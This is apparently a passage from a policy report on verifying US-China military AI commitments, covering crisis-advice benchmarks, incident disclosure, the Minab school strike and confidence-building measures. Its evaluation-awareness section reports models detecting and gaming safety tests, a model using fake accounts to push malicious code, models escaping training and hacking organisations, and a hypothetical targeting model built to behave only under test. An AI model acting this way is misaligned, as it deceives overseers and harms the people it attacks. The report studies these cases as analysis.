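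### Advice in a crisis

Some researchers have tested whether models recommend force, which is closer to military values. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) put language models in charge of imaginary countries in a wargame. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the game had eight countries and began from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in some cases to nuclear weapons. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 were the most cautious, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 the least. All of these models are American and long out of date.

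A later benchmark from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, included Chinese models. In its crisis scenarios, a model advises a named country by choosing from a set of responses. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that the Chinese model Qwen2 72B was the most likely to recommend force when advising four of the five main countries. For the fifth, Britain, it was the American model Llama 3.1 8B.

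CSIS then gave more than 400 crisis scenarios to DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek was significantly more hawkish than GPT-4o and Claude, but it resembled Google's Gemini and the small Llama model about as much as it resembled Qwen2, another Chinese model. Knowing that a model was Chinese would therefore not have told an analyst much about its advice. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* draws a stronger conclusion than these data support, presenting the result as a hawkish tendency that DeepSeek shares with other Chinese models.

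All the models also gave more hawkish advice to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China. Washington and Beijing both have reason to care, because an American officer who relied on such a model might get worse advice, and China might suffer the consequences. Crisis advice is therefore a promising subject for a first shared test set. The two governments could write scenarios about invented countries and learn about their models' tendencies without disclosing any weapon's performance. The questions would have to be new, since developers can already train on published ones.

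### From public models to military ones

A good score for a public model would still be weak evidence about an army's AI. Much military AI is narrow software that recognizes vehicles or steers missiles, and testing a chatbot provides no information about it. An army that does use a language model can retrain it, change its instructions or remove its safeguards.

Tests of public models are moderately useful for estimating what a rival could do and nearly useless for checking its promises about what it won't do. If a public Chinese model can plan a cyberattack, the Chinese army can probably have a model that does so at least as well. But the army's version may comply even if the public model refuses, because engineers can train refusals away far more easily than they can create a missing skill.

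Outsiders often cannot confirm which models an army uses. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was aiding China's military and intelligence services. *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the Chinese Defense Ministry dismissed this as "slander and smear". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) devoted an annex of a November report to Z.ai and the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force. The report also warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Even if every American suspicion were correct, tests of the downloadable versions would not show how the army had modified its own copies.

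### Models that recognize a test

The most serious objection is that a model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, and change its behavior. Even if the states have the right model and fair questions, the model could behave well on the test and worse in use, like a driver who slows down only near speed cameras.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports a test in which a pre-release Claude model considered, in 96 percent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that help people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

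*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' evaluation awareness rose within months from almost nothing to near the American level. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research lab Neo Research found this awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

This could greatly weaken the statistics. Suppose a model passes 1,000 cases but treats 960 of them as possible tests. In the worst case, it behaves well in those 960 only for that reason, so just 40 cases would count as evidence about real use. The upper bound on the failure rate would then rise from 300 in 100,000 uses to about 7,200.

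That is a worst case, for two reasons. A model may consider that a situation might be a test without acting differently because of it. And a model that was equally suspicious in real use would behave equally well there, so the 96 percent figure would be alarming only if the model could tell tests from real use. To find out, testers need to know how often it suspects a test in real use.

Anthropic has come closer to measuring a change in behavior. It examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity and judged that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure for the earlier model Opus 5 was 32 percent. However, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the behavior changed, or even in which direction.

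Experts who have studied the same models can still disagree about why a model behaves well in a test. During a British test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the difference. If a company and a friendly government cannot settle this question about models they have both examined, two rival governments are unlikely to settle it about military models that only one of them may examine.

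A dishonest state could also exploit the effect. Southland could train its targeting model to notice the signs of a test and request approval only then, so it would not need to hide a secret code there. If inspectors found that the model recognized tests, Southland could truthfully reply that most advanced models do.

One response is to make the test cases more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to give test environments realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. For a drone, this means sensor noise, plausible coordinates and a clock set to the right date. Southland cannot easily write such cases for a system it has never seen. It would do better to draw them at random from Northland's recordings of past missions, provided Northland commits to the recordings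 before it knows which ones Southland will choose. Small models that only sort images are probably less of a problem, since they have little capacity to reason about whether an image is part of a test.

The other response is to compare test results with records of actual use. OpenAI, for example, monitors its models during internal use as well as testing them. Suppose Northland's model passes 1,000 test cases, but the records of 10,000 real missions contain 50 failures. A model with that failure rate would pass all 1,000 cases less than 1 percent of the time. Either the cases were too easy or the model behaved differently when it recognized the test. Either way, Southland should rely on the records.

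This comparison requires Northland to open records that an army would rather keep secret. It also works only for conditions the army has already faced, so it can't cover a major war that neither state has fought yet. Military exercises could fill part of that gap, but a capable model might recognize an exercise as a test.

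## Disclosure of AI incidents

An army that keeps its mission records secret may still admit some of its failures. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system, or people's reliance on one, contributes to serious harm or breaks a rule that the state has accepted. For example, a drone might strike a school that its software misidentified as a barracks. A *near miss* is an event that would have become an incident if a person or luck had not prevented it, as when an officer notices the mistake and rejects the target. A *disclosure* is a state's account to others of an incident or near miss. It admits a failure, unlike routine self-reports, which usually claim that all is well.

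A state can disclose an AI incident privately to another government or publicly. A private notice can go out within minutes, include details that would embarrass leaders at home, and stop a rival from mistaking a malfunction for an attack. But only the recipient can check it. Survivors, journalists and satellite companies can contradict a public report, so lying in one is riskier.

### What an admission proves

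Few states would invent a failure of their own, so an admission is good evidence that the event happened. It is weaker evidence of candor if others had already found out. In August 2021, an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake a week after The New York Times published an investigation. By then, even a government that hid everything it could might have made the same admission.

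A state can also report an AI incident to excuse something it did on purpose. If Southland, the insincere imaginary state, deliberately sent drones across a border and then reported a software fault, its neighbor would need the drones' records to know whether the report was true.

Above all, an admission provides almost no information about how many other incidents the state has kept quiet. The number of reports that outsiders see is

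reports = missions × failure rate × share noticed × share disclosed

Suppose Northland, the sincere imaginary state, flies 10,000 drone missions and has 12 incidents. It monitors its drones closely, notices ten incidents and reports all ten. Southland also flies 10,000 missions and has 60 incidents, but it notices only 15 and reports none. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the examples below.) Northland looks less safe if judged by its reports, although its incident rate is one-fifth of Southland's.

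A report of zero failures can even count against an army that flies many missions. If the best comparable systems fail about once in 1,000 missions, an army with the same failure rate would have about one chance in 22,000 of completing 10,000 missions without a failure. If it reported none, it would more likely have missed failures or withheld them.

Civil aviation has handled this problem well. American pilots and air traffic controllers send NASA around 100,000 confidential safety reports a year, many of them about near misses, and the regulator generally does not penalize people for honest mistakes they report. Governments that condemned Northland for its ten incidents and praised Southland for having none would give both states a reason not to report incidents.

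### Why silence should be bad news

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, nobody can gain by staying silent. They wrote mainly about sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do, but the reasoning also applies to armies.

Suppose five armies have AI systems that fail 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 times per 1,000 missions. Each army knows its own rate and can prove it at no cost. If all five stay silent, outsiders assume the average, 5, so the army with a rate of 1 gains by disclosing. The average among the rest is then 6, so the armies with rates of 3 and 5 also gain by disclosing. The remaining two average 8, so the army with a rate of 7 discloses. Outsiders now know that the only silent army has a rate of 9. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

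The argument holds only if each army knows its failure rate and outsiders know that it does. This is doubtful even for leading AI companies, which have more time to review their logs than an army at war. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes how a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment in July 2026 and hacked OpenAI itself and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three other organizations that month.

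Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this kind of doubt protects the worst performers. In a simple version, armies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each army knows its own score with probability *q*. Armies that know they score below some cutoff *t* stay silent, and so do the armies that don't know. An army exactly at the cutoff gains nothing either way, so *t* must equal the average score of all the silent armies:

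*t* = [(1 − *q*) × ½ + *q* × *t* × *t*/2] ÷ [(1 − *q*) + *q* × *t*]

The cutoff is *t* = *s* ÷ (1 + *s*), where *s* is the square root of 1 − *q*. If *q* is 75 percent, the cutoff is one third, so an army with a low score of 0.05 can stay silent and outsiders will estimate its score at 0.33. Even if *q* is 96 percent, the worst sixth of the armies that know their scores stay silent.

An even bigger obstacle is that the safest army must prove its failure rate is low to start the unraveling. A crater and a flight log can prove that one mission went wrong, but proving a low rate requires showing that nearly all the others went right. Outsiders could confirm this by sampling sealed records of every mission, if such records existed. Without them, the safest army cannot prove that it is safer than the rest.

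Disclosure can also harm an army by showing an enemy when its weapons fail. Suppose that in the example with five armies, disclosing harms an army as much as 2.5 extra failures would. The armies with rates of 1 and 3 still disclose. The army with a rate of 5 does not, because silence makes its rate look like 7, and correcting that difference of 2 would help it less than disclosing would harm it. Three of the five armies stay silent, and outsiders can't tell which of the three is the worst.

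Finally, the audience has to be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which some players could reveal a secret number or say nothing, and gained when other players guessed that it was high. The guessers guessed too high when a player said nothing, so players with low numbers often gained by hiding them. Professional intelligence analysts are probably more skeptical, but they expect every army to keep secrets, so they have good reason not to treat silence as an admission.

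The argument works best for a single event that everyone can see and whose records one government clearly holds, such as a missile strike on a building.

### The US-China incident channel

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in May 2026 but did not formalize it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. By the next day, Beijing had not said whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the New York talks as the first AI dialogue between the two countries and as part of their trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

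The agreement became public only after Xi's state visit. On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) said that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, a White House fact sheet announced a regular "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China announced a dialogue and a channel for "AI-related incidents" the next day, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Both governments said the next round of the dialogue would take place by or in November.

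The two announcements give few details of how the channel would work. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

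The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's announcement uses "artificial intelligence". A government that wanted to avoid reporting a drone accident could argue that simple targeting software is not superintelligent.

It is also unclear whether the channel covers weapons. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that economic officials led the talks and that the two countries agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

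Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the mechanism requires only an acknowledgment of shared vulnerabilities, not strategic trust. Sun wants designated contacts, a system for classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubted that the two governments would use the channel effectively and noted that it leaves out private companies. This gap is serious because a company will often learn of an incident before its government does. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for fast, shared incident reporting, and Amodei proposed a global alert system, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

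A channel is also useless if nobody answers it. Lim and Kok note that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

The November talks seem to have settled few of these questions. On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish the alert channel, which suggests it was not yet operating. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* says the Shenzhen dialogue was expected to create it. In an interview after the summit, Bessent talked about human involvement in military decisions, but AsiaOne's account does not mention the channel. Trump said the leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026). Neither government appears to have published a definition of an incident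 since then. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Joining the channel is weak evidence that a state will be honest, because Southland would join too. The first good evidence would be a notice about an incident that the other side had not already discovered.

### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

Nuclear accidents are the closest precedent. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and Moscow did not warn its neighbors. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometers away. Swedish officials traced the fallout to the Soviet Union and asked Moscow about it. Soviet officials at first denied any accident, then announced it in a few sentences that evening.

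Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It is much more specific than anything the United States and China have published about their channel.

| | 1986 convention | US-China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| What requires notice | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect another state's safety | Not public |
| Who receives it | States that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency | The other government |
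| What it contains | Time, place, type of accident, likely cause and expected spread, among other things | Not public |
| Who answers | Named contacts, available at all hours | Not public |
| Whether outsiders could detect a concealed incident | Often, with radiation monitors | Sometimes |

The convention has no penalty for a state that stays silent. It relies heavily on neighbors being able to measure radiation that crosses their borders. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a secret Soviet plant near Kyshtym, in the Urals. The fallout landed inside the Soviet Union, and Moscow did not acknowledge the accident for more than thirty years.

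Some AI incidents would be detected abroad, as Chernobyl was, because a country will notice when one of its companies is hacked or something explodes on its territory. Others, such as a drone attacking its own side's trucks on a test range, could be kept secret, as the Kyshtym nuclear accident was. A duty to report incidents that affect another country would therefore be fairly enforceable, but a duty to report the rest would depend on whistleblowers and honesty. Almost all near misses would fall under the second duty.

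The nuclear precedent is also weakest for weapons. The convention requires states to give notice of certain reactor accidents, including those at military reactors, but lets them choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of US-Israeli strikes on Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Wan and colleagues identify it as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. They cite the Iranian authorities' count of 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) puts the number of children at about 120. These figures may be compatible, but only the Iranian count includes adults.

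There is less agreement about the cause. Wan and colleagues cite Military Times, which investigated and concluded that the likely cause was a targeting failure, not a malfunction. On this account, the Maven Smart System, a Palantir AI platform used by the Pentagon, had processed old data that still classified the site as a military compound. The building had been a school for over a decade. Newsweek describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

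These are three different failures, and all of them may have contributed. An old database entry could mislead a careful officer who used no AI. An ignored warning would mean somebody had the right information and others failed to act on it. Over-reliance on AI would be the automation bias that the Political Declaration says states should train their personnel against.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). This is consistent with the Military Times account, since a program can work as designed and still display an entry ten years out of date. Whether that counts as the software's fault depends partly on whether it should have flagged the entry's age.

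Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reports that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Since Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses its model, his remark about the human decision is evidence about the general arrangement but very weak evidence about what happened that day.

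By 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released its findings. By contrast, the US military took just under seven months to publish a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages on an American aircraft's October 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people.

Everyone knows that the Pentagon holds most of the records on Minab, so the unraveling argument applies better here than to incidents that nobody noticed. Suppose that 80 in 100 governments with records of a careless decision would stay silent this long, as would 30 in 100 with records of a careful one. An observer who was 50 percent confident that the decision was careful should then lower that confidence to 27 percent because of the silence. If secrecy and lawsuits would keep 60 in 100 governments silent even when their records showed a careful decision, the observer's confidence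 should fall only to 43 percent.

### What a full disclosure would contain

To let others judge whether the United States followed its stated principles, the Pentagon would have to disclose at least:

- where the crew aimed the missile and where it landed, which would separate a wrong target from a malfunction;
- who classified the site as military, when anyone last reviewed the entry, and who received any warnings;
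- whether Maven or a language model proposed the target, ranked it or only displayed it, and whether the screen showed the age of the data;
- who approved the strike, whether that person could refuse, what they saw and for how long;
- the legal review and the estimate of civilian harm;
- how many other targets rested on equally old data, and how many proposed targets officers rejected;
- what the Pentagon has changed since.

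The approval record is the most important evidence of human control, and the pace of the campaign cannot replace it. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That pace does not rule out careful review, because four officers working around the clock could have spent five minutes on each target, and planners may have approved many fixed sites before the war began.

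Information about other targets matters most for judging testing and care in general, because one terrible mistake could be the only one among a thousand targets or one of fifty. Outside reviewers could check a random sample of 300 files instead of opening every one. If they found no similar error in the sample, it would be unlikely that more than about 1 percent of all the files had one.

Outsiders could check some of this. Old commercial satellite images might show when the compound became a school, and the crater shows where the missile landed. They would find it much harder to check what was on an officer's screen. No outside body is known to have received a hash of the screen records at the time, so a skeptic in Tehran or Beijing could say that someone had edited them. Testimony under oath to Congress would help, particularly if several officers gave consistent accounts of the same few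 minutes.

The Pentagon has a fair reason to withhold part of the list. An enemy that knew how often the Pentagon updates its target files would know how long a newly moved headquarters might stay safe. But disclosing the age of the entry for one destroyed school would tell an enemy much less, and the Pentagon could show the more sensitive files to allies in private.

A complete disclosure might show that an officer looked at a ten-year-old description of the building for a few seconds and approved the strike. That approval would satisfy Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding, but it would not be human control, because nothing on the screen would have shown the officer that the building was a school.

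## Confidence-building measures

Two governments that cannot inspect each other's drones can still agree on how the drones should behave when they meet. Such an agreement is a *confidence-building measure*, an exchange of information or a rule of conduct that states agree on so that they are less likely to misread each other, usually without inspection. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas's 2024 report for the UN's disarmament research institute, quotes a standard definition that begins "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation".

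Verification checks whether a state is keeping a promise. A confidence-building measure is meant to prevent a war that neither side wants, and it can succeed without proving anything about compliance. Suppose Northland, the sincere imaginary state, flies 40 drones toward its border for training. Its neighbor sees them on radar and puts the chance of an attack at 10 percent. If states announce 90 percent of real training flights, and attackers announce 60 percent of attacks as training, an announcement should lower the neighbor's estimate to about 7 percent, while the lack of one should raise it to about 31 percent. (These numbers are invented.) The announcement reassures the neighbor only slightly because Southland, the insincere state, could send the same one as cover. As with self-reports, a missing announcement is stronger evidence than an announcement.

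In practice, confidence-building measures and verification overlap. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) separates behavior-based measures, such as hotlines and regular talks, from capability-based ones, which include data exchanges and verification agreements.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft shadowed each other at very close range. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed in the Norwegian Sea just after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, whose main rules were:

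- Ships that follow the other side's ships must keep far enough away to avoid a collision, and must not endanger or embarrass them.
- Ships must stay clear of the other side's formations.
- Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges.
- Pilots must approach with the greatest caution, and must not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.
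- Each side must normally give three to five days' notice of activities on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The navies also needed a common language. They used the flags and lights of the International Code of Signals, and added a table of short codes for situations that warships often meet. A captain could use these codes to announce that the ship was about to launch aircraft or fire missiles in an exercise. A captain could also signal a steering failure, so that a sudden turn looked less like an attempt to ram.

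Naval attachés exchanged reports of incidents, and officers from both navies met once a year to review them, often with photographs. They met in private, which let them admit mistakes without embarrassing their governments. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

An often-cited estimate is that serious incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a few years after the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Relations between the two countries were also improving at the time, so the agreement may not explain the whole decline. It also did not end deliberate harassment. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over passage through Soviet territorial waters that the agreement had not settled. In 2016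 Russian jets flew simulated attack runs within about 10 meters of the American destroyer Donald Cook.

Almost every rule concerned something that the other crew could see and photograph. Neither navy had to disclose what weapons it carried or what orders its captains had. The agreement was therefore fairly easy to check and required the navies to give up almost no secrecy, but it covered only conduct at sea and did not limit either fleet.

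The United States and China have similar agreements from 1998 and 2014. Their officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed the past year's compliance with the 2014 rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The US-China agreements have a weaker record. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre note in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) that incidents between the two countries continued after both agreements were signed. China has also used the meetings as leverage, canceling the maritime talks in August 2022 to protest the US House speaker's visit to Taiwan. The talks did not resume until 2024.

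One likely reason for the difference is that both Cold War navies operated far from home and shadowed each other, so both gained from safer encounters. Most US-China encounters happen near China, whose government would rather the Americans left. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023), the proceedings of a workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, cites researchers who think the Chinese military sees such measures as normalizing "increasingly brazen behavior".

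### The Vienna Document

European states went further on land. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 governments agreed to give one another notice of major maneuvers and to invite observers voluntarily. The Stockholm Document of 1986 made the measures verifiable, as Puscas recounts. The Vienna Document followed in 1990, and governments last updated it in 2011. It applies to the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), and is politically but not legally binding. It works as follows:

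1. **Data.** Every December, each state gives the others a list of its forces in the zone, including the units, their peacetime locations, their personnel and their major weapons.
2. **Notice.** A state announces an exercise at least 42 days ahead if it will involve at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, among other thresholds.
3. **Observers.** The state invites observers from all the other members if the exercise reaches 13,000 troops or 300 tanks.
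4. **Questions.** A state worried by unusual military activity can demand an explanation within 48 hours, then call a meeting.
5. **Inspections.** Each state must accept up to three inspections of a chosen area every year, and additional visits to check the data on particular units.

The inspections make this partly a verification system, but a limited one. A team of up to four people has 48 hours for each inspection, so three inspections a year cover at most six days in a country as large as Russia. The zone also excludes Russian territory east of the Urals.

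The thresholds created obvious ways around the rules. For its Zapad exercise with Belarus in 2017, Russia announced 12,700 troops, 300 below the level that required observers, while some Western estimates were 60,000 or more. A state can also skip the 42 days' notice if it doesn't tell its own troops about an exercise in advance. Russia held such an exercise with about 150,000 troops in February 2014, while its soldiers were taking over Crimea.

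### Proposals for military AI

Autonomous craft can make misreading an adversary's intent more likely. Horowitz and Scharre point out that if a drone fires on a patrol boat, the boat's government may not know whether the drone's commanders intended it to. The commanders may also be unable to recall a drone that has lost its radio link. Errors on a military's own side can cause misreadings too. Shoker and colleagues describe how the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but said nothing because he trusted the Vincennes's more advanced system over his own judgment.

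#### Rules for encounters

The most developed idea is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modeled partly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would agree on how autonomous ships and aircraft behave around each other, tell one another about deployments in disputed areas, and discuss problems between militaries. The main advantage for a state checking compliance, which Horowitz and Scharre note, is that outsiders can see what a craft does even if they can't read its code. A state could also announce that its craft will fire only if fired upon, and if every state adopted that rule, no craft would fire first.

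To cover drones, the 1972 agreement would need one large change, the addition of fixed minimum distances. It has none, partly because the American negotiators opposed them, and relies on captains to use caution. A drone's software needs a number, such as 500 meters. Numbers make violations easier to prove, but a state could keep its drones at 501 meters, much as Russia kept its announced troop numbers just below 13,000.

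If an observer recorded 200 encounters and the drones kept their distance in every one, the observer could be 95 percent confident that the drones break the rule in less than about 1.5 percent of similar encounters. This would provide evidence about a system claim without requiring anyone to reveal secrets. It would not show whether a person was steering the drones, and a software update could quickly change their behavior.

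Whether states follow a rule also depends on their incentives. Before the First World War, international law required warships to stop merchant ships and provide for their crews' safety before sinking them. A submarine that surfaced to do this could easily be sunk, so navies abandoned the rule. States would probably keep a rule against dangerous approaches by drones in peacetime, when it puts them at little disadvantage, and drop it in a war if it made their drones easy targets.

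#### Visible marking

States could mark autonomous craft with paint, lights, flags or radio signals. A patrol boat captain who noticed the mark would know not to expect a human reply and might keep farther away.

A mark identifying a drone as autonomous or remotely operated shows only what its owner wants others to believe. Horowitz and Scharre contrast this with a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath, which others can see for themselves. A state can paint either mark on any drone, so the mark is credible only if lying brings little advantage. But marking a drone as remotely operated would reveal to an enemy that jamming might stop it, so its owner has a good reason to mark it as autonomous. Many drones can also switch modes in flight. A light could show the current mode, but observers would have to trust the software that controls it.

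#### Closed areas

Governments could keep autonomous craft out of demilitarized zones, airliner routes or waters that several states claim. Radar cannot show whether a drone is autonomous or remotely operated, so a state could say that a pilot was flying it. Closing the area to all uncrewed craft would remove that excuse, but it would also ban some drones that pose less danger.

The harder problem is political, because governments usually disagree about who owns the most dangerous areas, and a state may fear that staying out of one will weaken its claim. Horowitz and Scharre expect closed areas to work best where the parties already accept that a dispute exists and have other rules for keeping their forces apart.

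#### Doctrine and testing standards

A state could publish how it tests military AI without publishing the results, as with legal reviews of weapons. Other governments would learn which conditions it tests for and what its officers are supposed to do when a system fails. They could later compare this account with what they see. For example, if a state's published doctrine says that its drones return home when they lose contact, a neighbor that sees one circling for an hour after a jamming exercise could ask why it didn't return.

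Horowitz and Scharre also discuss common international testing standards, but concede that these could not be enforced or verified. If such exchanges worked, they would also help a rival build more reliable weapons, so a government would have to decide whether enemy drones are more dangerous to it when they work or when they malfunction.

Shoker and colleagues propose similar exchanges for large general-purpose models, including published descriptions of a model's limits, shared data sets and evaluations, and joint attempts to make models misbehave. They argue that states can share much of this safely because safety research is separate from performance research. The two are harder to separate in weapons, since a drone that misidentifies fewer schools will probably also miss fewer tanks. They also propose watermarks to help officials tell real videos from fakes. In March 2022 a fake video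 showed Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender, and a convincing fake of a leader ordering an attack could start a crisis.

#### Observers at demonstrations

Shoker and colleagues cite the practice of inviting foreign observers to military exercises. For AI, a state could fly armed drones in front of foreign officers, cut the radio link, and let the officers see whether the drones hold fire. If they did, the observers would learn only that the army has at least one version of the software that holds fire, because the state could have loaded that version just for the demonstration.

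Observers at a large exercise might learn more from the people than from the drones. If they counted 300 drones and 10 officers at consoles, they would have good reason to doubt that officers could consider each target in a war. Southland could bring in extra officers for the visit, but if the exercise were held every year, it would have to find and train them every year.

Besides a promise of human control over nuclear launches, Horowitz and Scharre suggest a ban on uncrewed nuclear-armed bombers and submarines. The ban would be easier to observe because a cockpit can be photographed much more easily than code.

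### The US-China memorandum on military crises

On 26 September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, China announced that the Chinese and U.S. militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" (Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026)). ABC News described the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details. The memorandum is separate from the planned channel for AI incidents, and neither government has said whether it will mention autonomous weapons.

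A US-Chinese working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). On 13 November a Chinese defense spokesperson said the meeting had covered ways to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, but did not mention a signing (Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026)). Two days later the Russian magazine Profile cited a South China Morning Post report that disagreements within the Trump administration were slowing the talks, and that the two countries were trying to reach an agreement before the Shenzhen summit.

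They seem to have missed that target. On 19 November, Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms when he met Trump and Putin in Shenzhen. The three leaders' statement, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), mentions neither military crisis lines nor AI. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026), published the next day, surveys recent military contacts but does not report a signature. The memorandum was therefore probably still unsigned.

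The United States and China already have lines they could use, including a telephone link between their defense ministries that dates from 2008, but American officials have had trouble getting an answer. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, the Chinese military refused a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China's defense ministry said the shootdown had not created a proper atmosphere for talks. Shoker and colleagues report another explanation from a researcher, that Chinese officers mainly want to avoid blame for a mistake.

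By contrast, American and Soviet leaders used their hotline during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. They had set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed them the danger of slow messages. The memorandum would add the most if it required a named officer to answer within a fixed time, even during a dispute between the two governments. Regular test calls would show that the equipment worked and that somebody was on duty, but test calls in calm periods would not have predicted the 2023 refusal, which was deliberate.

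Even a hotline that officers always answer may be too slow for autonomous weapons. Two groups of drones could exchange fire within seconds, before anyone picked up a telephone. States would need to agree on rules of behavior beforehand to prevent that first exchange, since a call could only stop later attacks.

### Whether such measures should come first

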